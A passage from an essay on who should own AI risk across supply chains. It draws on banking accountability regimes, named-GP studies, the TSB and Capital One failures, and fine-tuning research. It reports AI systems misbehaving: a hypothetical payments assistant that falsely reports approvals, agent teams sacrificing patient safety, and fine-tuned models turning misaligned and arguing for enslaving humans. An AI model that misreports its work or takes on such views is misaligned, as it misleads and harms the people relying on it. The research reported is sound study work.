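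Small firms are the hardest to recover from. A fine-tuner with 20 employees might be unable to pay its £240,000 share of a £1.2 million loss. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree to waive recourse against a small company whose software it builds into its own product. The EU defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. It justifies the exception as support for innovation, and points out that the injured person can still claim from the manufacturer of the whole product. But a fine-tuner could then pay nothing even if its own training had weakened the model's refusals.

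Joint and several liability does not help victims if every liable firm is bankrupt. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims in that case through special schemes, preferably without using public money. Nuclear law addresses the problem by requiring the operator to have the money or insurance before it runs the plant. Regulators could ask the same of whichever firm answers to the public for an AI system. A bank could meet that requirement fairly easily, but a start-up selling its own payments agent would first have to find an insurer willing to cover it.

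## Does naming an accountable person change how a risk is managed?

All four views assume that people manage a risk better when somebody clearly owns it. This is plausible, because a person who expects to have to explain a failure has a reason to look for trouble early. But an organisation can also write a name in its risk register and change nothing else. Nobody appears to have tested the assumption on a chain of AI firms, though researchers have tested versions of it in banks and doctors' surgeries and, in 2026, on teams of AI agents.

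### How banking regulators put a name to a duty

Few senior bankers had to answer for the financial crisis of 2008. Some said they had not known what was going on, and others hid behind decisions that a committee had taken together. A British parliamentary commission wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", a line that the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes in explaining why the regime exists. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.)

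The regime has applied to banks since March 2016. A bank must put a named person in charge of areas such as finance, or technology and operations, and the regulators must approve that person first. The bank divides a list of prescribed responsibilities among its senior managers, including one for its approach to outsourcing. The legal scholar Hickman counts 21 of these responsibilities in *Reforming Bank Culture*, each of which should go to one person. Every senior manager has a written statement of duties, and the bank draws up a map of how these duties fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control, and must delegate with care.

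Pay also puts pressure on senior managers to control risks. Under separate, older rules, banks hold back part of a senior manager's bonus for a set period so they can cancel it if a risk in that manager's area turns into a loss.

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) began in mid-2018 and worked in much the same way. Banks had to assign specific responsibilities to "accountable persons", meaning senior executives and directors, and defer their variable pay. Australia has since replaced it with the broader Financial Accountability Regime.

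### What bankers report

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation, and about 120 answered the main questions. Of these, 96% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 94% of the senior managers who replied. Almost all the firms said they had built the regime into their everyday practice to some degree.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The PRA asked firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, and it advises some caution for that reason. The question concerned industry-wide behaviour, which a manager at one bank can only partly see. Because all banks came under the regime at the same time, the PRA could not compare them with banks that had no named managers.

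An outside survey gives the PRA some support. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks employees of its member firms each year whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees had no reason to please a regulator, but the rise could also reflect the growing range of staff surveyed or a change of leadership at a few large banks.

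Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Over about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA 16 reports of disciplining a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, or one for every 490 senior posts. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added to these cuts.

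Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied how a named duty might change what an executive does. They started from the psychological idea that fast, intuitive thinking is prone to overconfidence and groupthink. Sheedy's *Risk Governance* summarises earlier experiments in which people who expected somebody to judge their decisions searched for more information and prepared for counter-arguments. The researchers ran a survey and interviewed 41 people in 15 Australian organisations. They concluded that the BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that this made them more diligent about risk.

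Interviewees said that committees became less prone to groupthink because members knew that individuals would answer for the outcome, and that senior managers consulted risk staff more often (Canestrari-Soh, 2021, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*). One interviewee described workshops lasting several hours in which executives worked through five or six case studies to find out where their duties overlapped. A similar exercise might have exposed the gap between the four firms' risk registers in the payments case. The most common complaint was about paperwork, and the researchers found little sign of excessive fear or stress.

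However, the interviewees worked in risk, compliance and assurance, and 18 of the 41 were accountable persons themselves. People in these jobs gain influence when colleagues consult them more, and few would want to tell a researcher that their own duties made no difference. Sheedy also reports that executives registered as accountable persons felt the most accountable. Being named may explain this, but they were also among the most senior people in their firms and may have felt that way before the BEAR.

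The results are also harder to interpret because the BEAR began during a run of scandals and a public inquiry into Australian finance. When Westpac's failures over money laundering came to light in late 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh thinks the BEAR strengthened this response because executives feared the same fate, but warns that the effect may fade along with memories of the scandals. By early 2021 the Australian regulator had brought no enforcement cases under the regime.

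For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented Britain's regime or worked under it. Interviewees recalled that firms had worked intensely on it in 2016, but felt that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. They agreed that accountability and documentation had improved, but not that culture had. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, report that some described managers who avoided risk and called in lawyers for fear of personal liability. Such managers may become better at defending their decisions without improving them.

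Hickman had argued earlier that the regime was sound in principle but fell short in practice, partly because regulators seldom enforced it. At that point they had imposed one penalty, on Jes Staley of Barclays for trying to identify a whistleblower, and it was a fraction of his yearly pay. (The PRA later also fined TSB's former chief information officer.) But Hickman conceded that there might be few penalties because the regime was preventing misconduct. The low number of penalties therefore cannot show whether the regime works.

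### Cutting back the paperwork

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out a plan in April to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The government would also remove from legislation the requirement for firms to certify annually that less senior staff in important roles are fit for their jobs. Several respondents to its consultation said the certificate had become a formality.

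In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers fear replacing approval with notification could let in "bad apples".

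Senior managers would keep their individual duties under these plans, but some respondents warned the government that cutting too many senior roles could leave risks without a clear owner or give the remaining managers too many to handle.

A risk can also lose its owner when a manager falls ill or resigns. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) therefore applies the conduct rules for senior managers to anyone temporarily filling in for one. Three respondents replied that if stand-ins had to meet this standard, firms should be able to give them the job's prescribed responsibilities.

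### A named doctor for every patient over 75

England provided a better test. From April 2014, the National Health Service required general practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable GP (family doctor) and to tell the patient who it was. The aim was for older patients to see the same doctor more often, which might keep them healthier and out of hospital.

*Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* (Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) uses regression discontinuity to study a rule that gave patients aged 75 and over a named accountable GP. People just under 75 need much the same care as people just over it, so if an outcome changes suddenly at 75, the rule is the likely cause. In the records of 255,469 patients at 200 practices, the share with a named GP rose from 3.5% to 79.8% at the age limit.

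Since some older patients had no named GP and a few younger ones did, the researchers estimated the effect on patients who got one because of the rule. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of a named GP = jump in the outcome at 75 ÷ (0.798 − 0.035)

Their main outcome was an index of continuity, the share of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor the patient saw most. The Health Foundation, the charity where the researchers worked, gives the example of a patient who has three of five contacts with the same GP and so scores 0.6. If the average score had jumped by 0.04 at age 75, the estimated effect would have been 0.04 ÷ 0.763, or about 0.05.

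The estimated change in the share of contacts that were with the patient's usual doctor was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Even the top of that range would mean two more such contacts in every hundred. Patients did not see GPs more often, and GPs did not refer more of them to specialists. Cholesterol tests fell slightly, but that difference existed before the rule.

The study covered only nine months. According to the medical magazine Pulse, the Department of Health said this gave the benefits little time to appear. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it, using a sample from 139 practices. Its continuity index, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.434 to 0.403 for patients aged 75 and over, and from 0.422 to 0.397 for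 younger ones. The small difference between these falls could easily be due to chance.

Emergency hospital admissions rose in both groups, and more steeply among the older patients, but the researchers could not tell whether the rule contributed. The comparison became weaker from April 2015, halfway through the follow-up, when the health service began extending named GPs to younger patients.

Most patients already had a doctor listed for them on the practice's computer, so the main change under the named GP rule was that the practice now told them who it was. *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* reports that 75% of people in this age group had a preferred doctor, but practices did not have to ask who it was. The rule also did not guarantee that patients would see their named GP. Tammes and colleagues point out that this depends on the doctor's workload and working hours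 and on the practice's opening hours.

Swedish results are similar. Ellegård, Anell and Kjellsson (2024), in *Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care*, followed 66,063 patients for up to four years after their first diagnosis of a chronic illness. Patients with a named GP saw their usual doctor at 48.4% of visits on average, compared with 45.7% for patients without one. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and compared patients within the same practice. They suggest that practices without named GPs may have had other ways of keeping patients with one doctor.

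None of these studies measured whether GPs felt more accountable or took more care in ways the records do not show. But unlike the banking surveys, they do not rely on self-reported behaviour, and they found no evidence that naming someone is enough on its own to change how a risk is managed.

### Risk ownership in company performance studies

Many companies practise enterprise risk management: they manage all their risks together, usually with a risk register, named owners and often a chief risk officer. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) found that investors valued American insurers with such programmes about 20% more highly, relative to their assets, than other insurers. But Pagach and Warr (2010) found little change in most measures of performance at companies that had announced hiring a chief risk officer.

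Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) came closer to measuring authority. They rated American banks partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher ratings before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. This suggests that a risk officer's standing matters, but a cautious board could also explain the result, since it may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans.

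None of this research isolates the effect of giving each risk an owner. Companies usually introduce owners, registers, committees and reports together when they start a risk programme, so comparing companies can't separate their effects. Chief risk officers also typically monitor and challenge the business managers who own the risks, rather than owning the risks themselves.

Companies confuse the two jobs. In the Institute of Operational Risk's *Risk culture survey*, 72% of respondents said the risk function was accountable for risk culture at their firm, and only 28% said the business lines and other departments were. Practitioners found this startling, since most risks arise in the business lines. A risk department accountable for the habits of a sales team it does not manage is not a risk owner in ISO's sense.

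Better evidence would be hard to get because companies rarely publish how they govern risk internally, and two companies can use the same structure very differently. *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* gives these as reasons why any evaluation must be partly subjective.

### Risk owners in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI developers seldom name risk owners, even in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, by delegating authority over risks to particular senior executives, and it scored 75% on risk ownership.

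Nvidia and Anthropic scored 50% because they described roles related to risk without making ownership clear. Anthropic, for example, had a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, but the company did not specify in its framework whether this person owned the risks or advised those who did. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

Most of the frameworks did better on how the company would decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. A company can therefore have a clear procedure for approving a model but no clear owner for the risk after release. The frameworks were especially weak on evidence that a model would remain under control, the subject closest to alignment-relevant risk, with a median score of 6%.

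Although Microsoft named owners, it scored only 25% on governance overall, just above the median of 20% and well below Anthropic's 49%. These scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down. One of the researchers had also helped design the scheme from which the benchmark comes. Companies may have named more owners since the review, particularly as California now requires large developers to publish frameworks. Even a perfect score would show only that a company had named an owner, not that the owner had reduced any risk.

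### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Researchers can have a team of AI agents repeat the same job with and without a named owner, an experiment nobody can run on banks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked either a single agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model.

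The instructions set two goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost per patient should not exceed $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both the safety and cost goals, and teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

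The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility for safety, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who was responsible for the safety of the whole program | Power to fix it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All eight coders | Each coder could fix any part | Did not close the gap |
| Central | The project manager, to whom coders had to report concerns | The manager had no file-editing tools | Did not close the gap |
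| Safety lead | One coder | The lead could change any file | Worked on three models, uneven on two |
| Safety lead and written safety document | One coder | The lead could change any file | Worked most reliably |

Two of the arrangements failed. When all the coders were responsible, each was allowed to fix any safety problem, but none had sole responsibility for doing so. Under the central arrangement, only the project manager was responsible, but it had to rely on others to report problems and make changes. The lead, by contrast, had both the responsibility and the power to act. Having coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems.

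Srinivasan and colleagues also examined why the lead helped. They had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the ordinary team's, and the program from a team with a safety lead caught 26 points more. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the differences shrank to 4 and 6 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from an agent checking the whole program and acting on what it found.

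The written document worked differently. On its own, it raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points, or 14 after the same adjustment. The researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program but did not lead them to check the whole program.

This is still indirect evidence about the cause. The model that read the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The lead and the document together also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, the team in the main reported results did better than a single agent once it had an independent ethics lead with authority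 over the others.

All the models came from one company, and two of the four researchers work there. The goals also conflicted by design, so improving safety meant giving up more of the other goals. A hospital might reasonably disagree with the lead about how many healthy patients to treat to catch one more case.

### What has to come with the name

Each named GP was a single, identifiable owner, as was the safety lead, but only the lead gained the power to change the outcome. An owner needs time and money as well as permission. A letter does not give a GP with a full diary the time to see a patient more often, and a head of payments with no budget cannot bring back a clerk.

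The eight coders who shared responsibility had power, but that alone was not enough. An owner also has to know that a problem is theirs to solve. Australian bankers valued the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) for making clear who was "on the hook". When a risk arises from several people's work, someone has to define the owner's duty so that it covers the whole result.

It is less clear whether an owner must fear punishment. The banking regimes depend on that fear, but regulators have punished few people. The safety lead did its job without facing any penalty, though AI agents may be a poor guide because they have no careers to protect. A regular review by someone who can question the owner's decisions may have some of the same effect, while giving the owner less reason to seek legal advice. Threatening to punish an owner who has no authority mainly creates another moral crumple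 zone.

The contrast between banks and GP surgeries may also partly reflect how researchers measured the results. Many GPs might have said that the new rule made doctors more responsible if Barker and colleagues had asked them. Nobody has compared losses at similar banks with and without named managers, so the banking regimes may achieve less than bankers report.

In the payments case, the bank could have made its head of payments the owner of the combined risk, with a budget for checks and the right to suspend the assistant. That person could then have prevented the baker's loss without changing the model. But all the named owners in these studies worked within a single organisation or team. Unlike the safety lead, who could change any file the other agents had written, the head of payments could not change the developer's model.

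## Can a buyer own a risk that its suppliers create?

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. It had named one senior executive, Carlos Abarca, as the owner of the risk that the move would go wrong. Other companies had built and tested the platform, and it began to fail as soon as customers used it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes Abarca's part in detail and explains why the regulator fined him.

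### A platform with 85 suppliers behind it

TSB left Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015, expecting to save money by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build, test and run that version, so TSB's main supplier was also its sister company.

SABIS in turn planned to use 85 suppliers of its own, which were fourth parties to TSB. SABIS remained contractually responsible for their work, so TSB could hold SABIS to account if one of them failed. But TSB had no contracts with these suppliers, so it had no contractual right to demand evidence from them directly.

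Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining the bank. TSB's register of material risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's systems unstable or less resilient and harm its customers. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS.

TSB had early signs that it didn't know enough about the suppliers further down the chain. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still did not understand the risks in the full service SABIS would provide, including risks from fourth parties (SABIS's own suppliers). SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not have enough visibility. In February 2018 SABIS was still developing its method for managing suppliers. TSB had also moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these had repeated problems, some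 caused by defects that testing had missed. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

### From the suppliers' caveats to the board

On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked the four fourth parties it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three did so within a day and the last on 10 April. All but one added caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

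SABIS wrote to Abarca on 5 April with some early test results and said of the remaining tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It told him that three critical suppliers were confident in their infrastructure and that it expected to hear the same from the fourth. SABIS did not send him the suppliers' own statements, but he knew that some of the work was unfinished.

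Abarca signed his attestation on 17 April, the day SABIS finished the remaining tests. The other members of the executive committee signed identical attestations for their own departments, but his had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS was prepared, that it had confirmed it would have met its obligations by the time of the move, and that "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". He did not explain why he was satisfied. He had not asked SABIS for an updated letter or checked whether it had questioned what its suppliers told it.

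The next day the board considered a 972-page memorandum recommending the move. SABIS's letter was in an online store of evidence but not in the board's papers. The directors relied on one paragraph by Abarca, who relied on SABIS's letter, and SABIS relied on statements from its suppliers that contained caveats.

The four confirmations also covered only part of the chain. If each supplier independently had a 99% chance of being ready, there would be a 96% chance that all four critical suppliers were ready. But the contracts listed 11 suppliers of critical or important functions, and the chance that all 11 were ready would be 90%. For all 85 suppliers, it would be 43%. Even a small chance that each supplier isn't ready adds up quickly, so a buyer needs to know which suppliers its service depends on. These figures are not an estimate of TSB's risk, since a bank can often manage without a minor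 supplier for a while.

### What the failure cost

TSB moved its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but customers immediately ran into failures in online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB could not realistically go back to Lloyds's platform, because the move had ended its access. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

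TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an average of about £17 for each of the 1.9 million customers. In December 2022 the bank's two regulators fined it a further £48.65 million. Abarca's fine followed in April 2023, almost five years after the failure. The regulator started from 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he agreed to settle, which left £81,620, about a thousandth of what TSB paid in fines and redress.

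The regulators treated the failure to supervise SABIS as TSB's own fault, in line with the rule that a bank cannot outsource its responsibility. They did not fine SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority believed TSB had relied too much on SABIS because the two belonged to the same group.

### What naming Abarca achieved

Having an owner for the risk probably helped in 2017. TSB had planned to move on 5 November, and when the work fell behind, Abarca played a key part in postponing the move. His written duties also made it easier for the regulator to identify who should answer for the supervision of SABIS. Regulators had seldom been able to trace responsibility to individuals after the 2008 crisis.

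But naming Abarca did not ensure that he had the evidence he needed or that he would ask for it. He could not order a fourth party to finish a test, but he could have asked to read the fourth parties' statements, requested an updated letter, or told the board that he could not yet vouch for SABIS. By ISO's definition he had accountability and a good deal of authority, and his main failure was not using that authority.

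Naming Abarca as the person responsible for SABIS may even have weakened other checks. TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, yet the board relied on Abarca's word about SABIS. A director who knows a colleague is personally responsible for a supplier has less reason to ask for the supplier's letter. The regulator did not find that this happened, and the directors, who had 972 pages to read, may have missed the gap for that reason instead.

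It is also unclear how much a more demanding owner would have prevented. The regulator concluded that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but the direct causes were mostly problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB, found that SABIS had run performance tests in only one of the two data centres that would share the work. Abarca could have discovered that by asking where the tests had taken place, without knowing how to build a banking platform.

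### Capital One's firewall and Amazon's cloud

A supplier's system can also work as designed while the buyer sets up its own part badly. This happened at Capital One, a large American bank that kept customer data on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon divides responsibility for security with its customers much as Microsoft does in its matrix for AI. Amazon protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer protects what it puts on them, including the settings that control access to its data.

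In March 2019 a former Amazon engineer found a badly configured firewall that Capital One was running on a rented machine. She used the firewall to send a request to an internal Amazon service, which gave her the machine's temporary credentials. Those credentials allowed access to far more stored data than a firewall needs. She copied records on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

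Capital One controlled both the firewall's settings and the permissions attached to it, so the bank was responsible for the fault. But two US senators argued that Amazon was also to blame because it had known about this kind of attack and had not added a protection that its competitors offered. In November 2019, four months after Capital One announced the breach, Amazon introduced a safer version of the credentials service, though customers had to choose to require it. A supplier can therefore make a customer's mistake less dangerous even when the customer controls the setting.

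The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 but did not fine Amazon, the bank's cloud provider. It found that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and had then been slow to correct the problems. It also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board had not effectively held managers to account for some of the concerns the auditors did raise.

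Customers sued Capital One and Amazon, and a federal court in Virginia let part of the case against Amazon proceed. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon. Both companies denied liability, and the case settled before any court decided what a cloud supplier owes to its customers' customers.

The integrator made the same kind of mistake in the payments case when it gave the assistant access to every account, although one would have been enough. A bank can find and correct a setting like that no matter who built the model, but it has no setting that would correct the model's tendency to misreport.

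### Regulators that supervise the supplier

A bank can inspect its own settings but has little hope of supervising Amazon, even though many failures start with suppliers. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the European Union's first annual report on them. Banks also buy much of their most important AI. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms.

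The UK and the European Union have responded by overseeing some suppliers directly. The EU does this under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk.

| | UK critical third parties | EU critical providers under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates them | The Treasury | Three EU financial regulators together |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
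| Number by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 |
| Examples | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

The British regime came into force in January 2025 but had no firms to oversee for its first 18 months (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*). The first four designated firms, all cloud providers, came under oversight on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more followed in November and that the government expects the total to remain small.

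A designated firm must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee only the services on which the financial system depends, not the whole company.

The EU's version came first. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) covered the original 19 designations. Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with its inquiries, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can require banks to suspend their use of the supplier's service. That threat would be less credible against a cloud provider that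 hundreds of banks need every day than against a small company.

The overseers also have to supervise companies headquartered abroad. The EU's list includes some European subsidiaries of American firms, but the overseers could still have limited control over cloud providers, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026).

### No specialist AI developer on either list

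Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but neither list includes a specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated only cloud providers. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under the regime by the end of 2026, but this looked unlikely to happen in full.

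The EU may be next to oversee AI developers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that this could eventually happen. A developer might well prefer one overseer to separate inspections by hundreds of banks.

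Direct oversight would help because an overseer can press a developer for answers that a small bank can't insist on, and can compare reports from many banks. But the overseer would not own the risk, because both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. Both regimes also focus on keeping services running, which would not prevent a working model from reporting approvals that nobody gave.

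A bank's risk owner would also benefit from a counterpart inside the developer. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from a European Commission department, examines how developers that follow the EU's voluntary code should assign responsibility for systemic risk. These developers must assign four tasks: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who do this work enough staff, money, information and computing power. A bank would then know that somebody at the developer owned the most serious risks, though not necessarily the smaller ones.

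### What carries over to buying a model

The plainest lesson from TSB is that an owner should read the evidence rather than rely on assurances. Suppose the integrator in the payments case had told the bank, "Our suppliers have confirmed the model respects permission limits." The head of payments should have asked who tested the model, when, with which tools attached, and which tests were unfinished. The answers might have shown that the developer had tested the original model but nobody had tested the fine-tuned one.

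The directors also need to see the important caveats, though not every test result. A one-page list of what the suppliers have not yet shown would be more useful to them than a statement that an executive is satisfied.

Early problems should also prompt a new assessment. TSB treated the faults in its mobile app and cash machines largely as separate incidents to fix, although they were evidence about whether SABIS could deliver the rest. If the payments assistant falsely reported one approval during a trial, the bank should ask whether it could make similar false reports in other tasks, even if nobody lost any money.

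TSB also gave up its fallback on 12 April, ten days before the new platform went live. A bank that buys an AI assistant can instead keep its clerks and old payment screens for several months and return to them the same day if something goes wrong.

Buying a model is harder in other respects. SABIS built its platform for one bank, under contracts with agreed performance targets, and TSB still got weak assurance. A developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and has little reason to answer detailed questions from each of them. But a bank may trust an outside developer less than TSB trusted SABIS, its sister company.

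### Testing a platform and testing a model

The comparison with TSB is weakest on testing. A payment platform has a specification. If a customer transfers £100, for example, one account should fall by £100 and another should rise by £100. Engineers can simulate a million customers logging in on a Monday morning to see whether the system can handle the load. If it can't, they can look for the faulty code or setting. Such tests never catch everything, but they can reveal capacity problems like those at TSB.

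"Never claim permission you do not have" is harder to test, because a model can meet that situation in endlessly varied forms. The bank can only try a sample of tasks. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the model attempts a wrongful transfer in fewer than one task in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no wrongful attempt in *n* independent tests would be:

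(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000, so the bank would need about that many tests without a single wrongful attempt. To show that the rate was below one in 200,000, it would need about 600,000.

Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those in the tests. A new tool or an unusual instruction could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing. A model may also behave better if it can tell it is being tested. If the developer replaces the model behind its API, the bank would have to repeat the tests, because the earlier results describe a model it no longer uses.

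The bank can reduce this difficulty by putting some safeguards outside the model. Ordinary software could reject every transfer from a tax reserve, whatever the assistant requested, and the bank could test that rule much like any other payment software. The bank could also accept an approval only if the baker gave it in the bank's own app, instead of relying on the assistant's report. Either measure would have prevented the baker's loss, and the head of payments could have owned either one without knowing how the developer trained the model.

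External limits work best for actions that software can recognise and block, and are much less effective against misleading answers. If the baker asks whether it is safe to delay a tax payment, no permission setting can ensure that the assistant replies honestly. The bank could stop the assistant from discussing tax, but making its answers more honest would probably require changing the model.

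## Which firm in the chain can change how a model behaves?

Making a model's answers more honest usually means changing its weights. In the payments case, both the developer, which trained the model, and the fine-tuner, which trained it again, could do that. If the firm that controls a risk should own it, ownership depends partly on how much of the developer's safety training remains after fine-tuning.

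### Undoing safety training for 20 cents

Very little of a developer's safety training may survive fine-tuning by a customer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant going along with harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of harmful test requests that drew a fully harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%.

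They also trained the model on a standard set of harmless instructions. Nobody had designed this data to weaken refusals, yet the share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 30%. The fine-tuner in the payments case could have weakened its model's refusals in the same way by training it on innocent-looking banking conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so these percentages can't be used to predict how current models behave. Later experiments found that fine-tuning can change much more than refusals.

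### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some of the misaligned answers recommended fraud or violence, and others argued that AI should enslave people.

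The eight questions produced the effect unusually often. On a longer list that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of answers were misaligned. The effect was weaker in several open-weight models, but with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, about half the answers to the main questions were misaligned.

In control experiments, training on 6,000 examples of secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the damage seems to have come from examples in which the assistant harmed a user who trusted it.

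In a third comparison, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, and it accepted about 65% of them in a standard test. The copy trained on insecure code accepted only about 4%, although its answers to ordinary questions were far worse. If the fine-tuner in the payments case had tested its model by counting refusals before and after training, it would have largely missed the problem.

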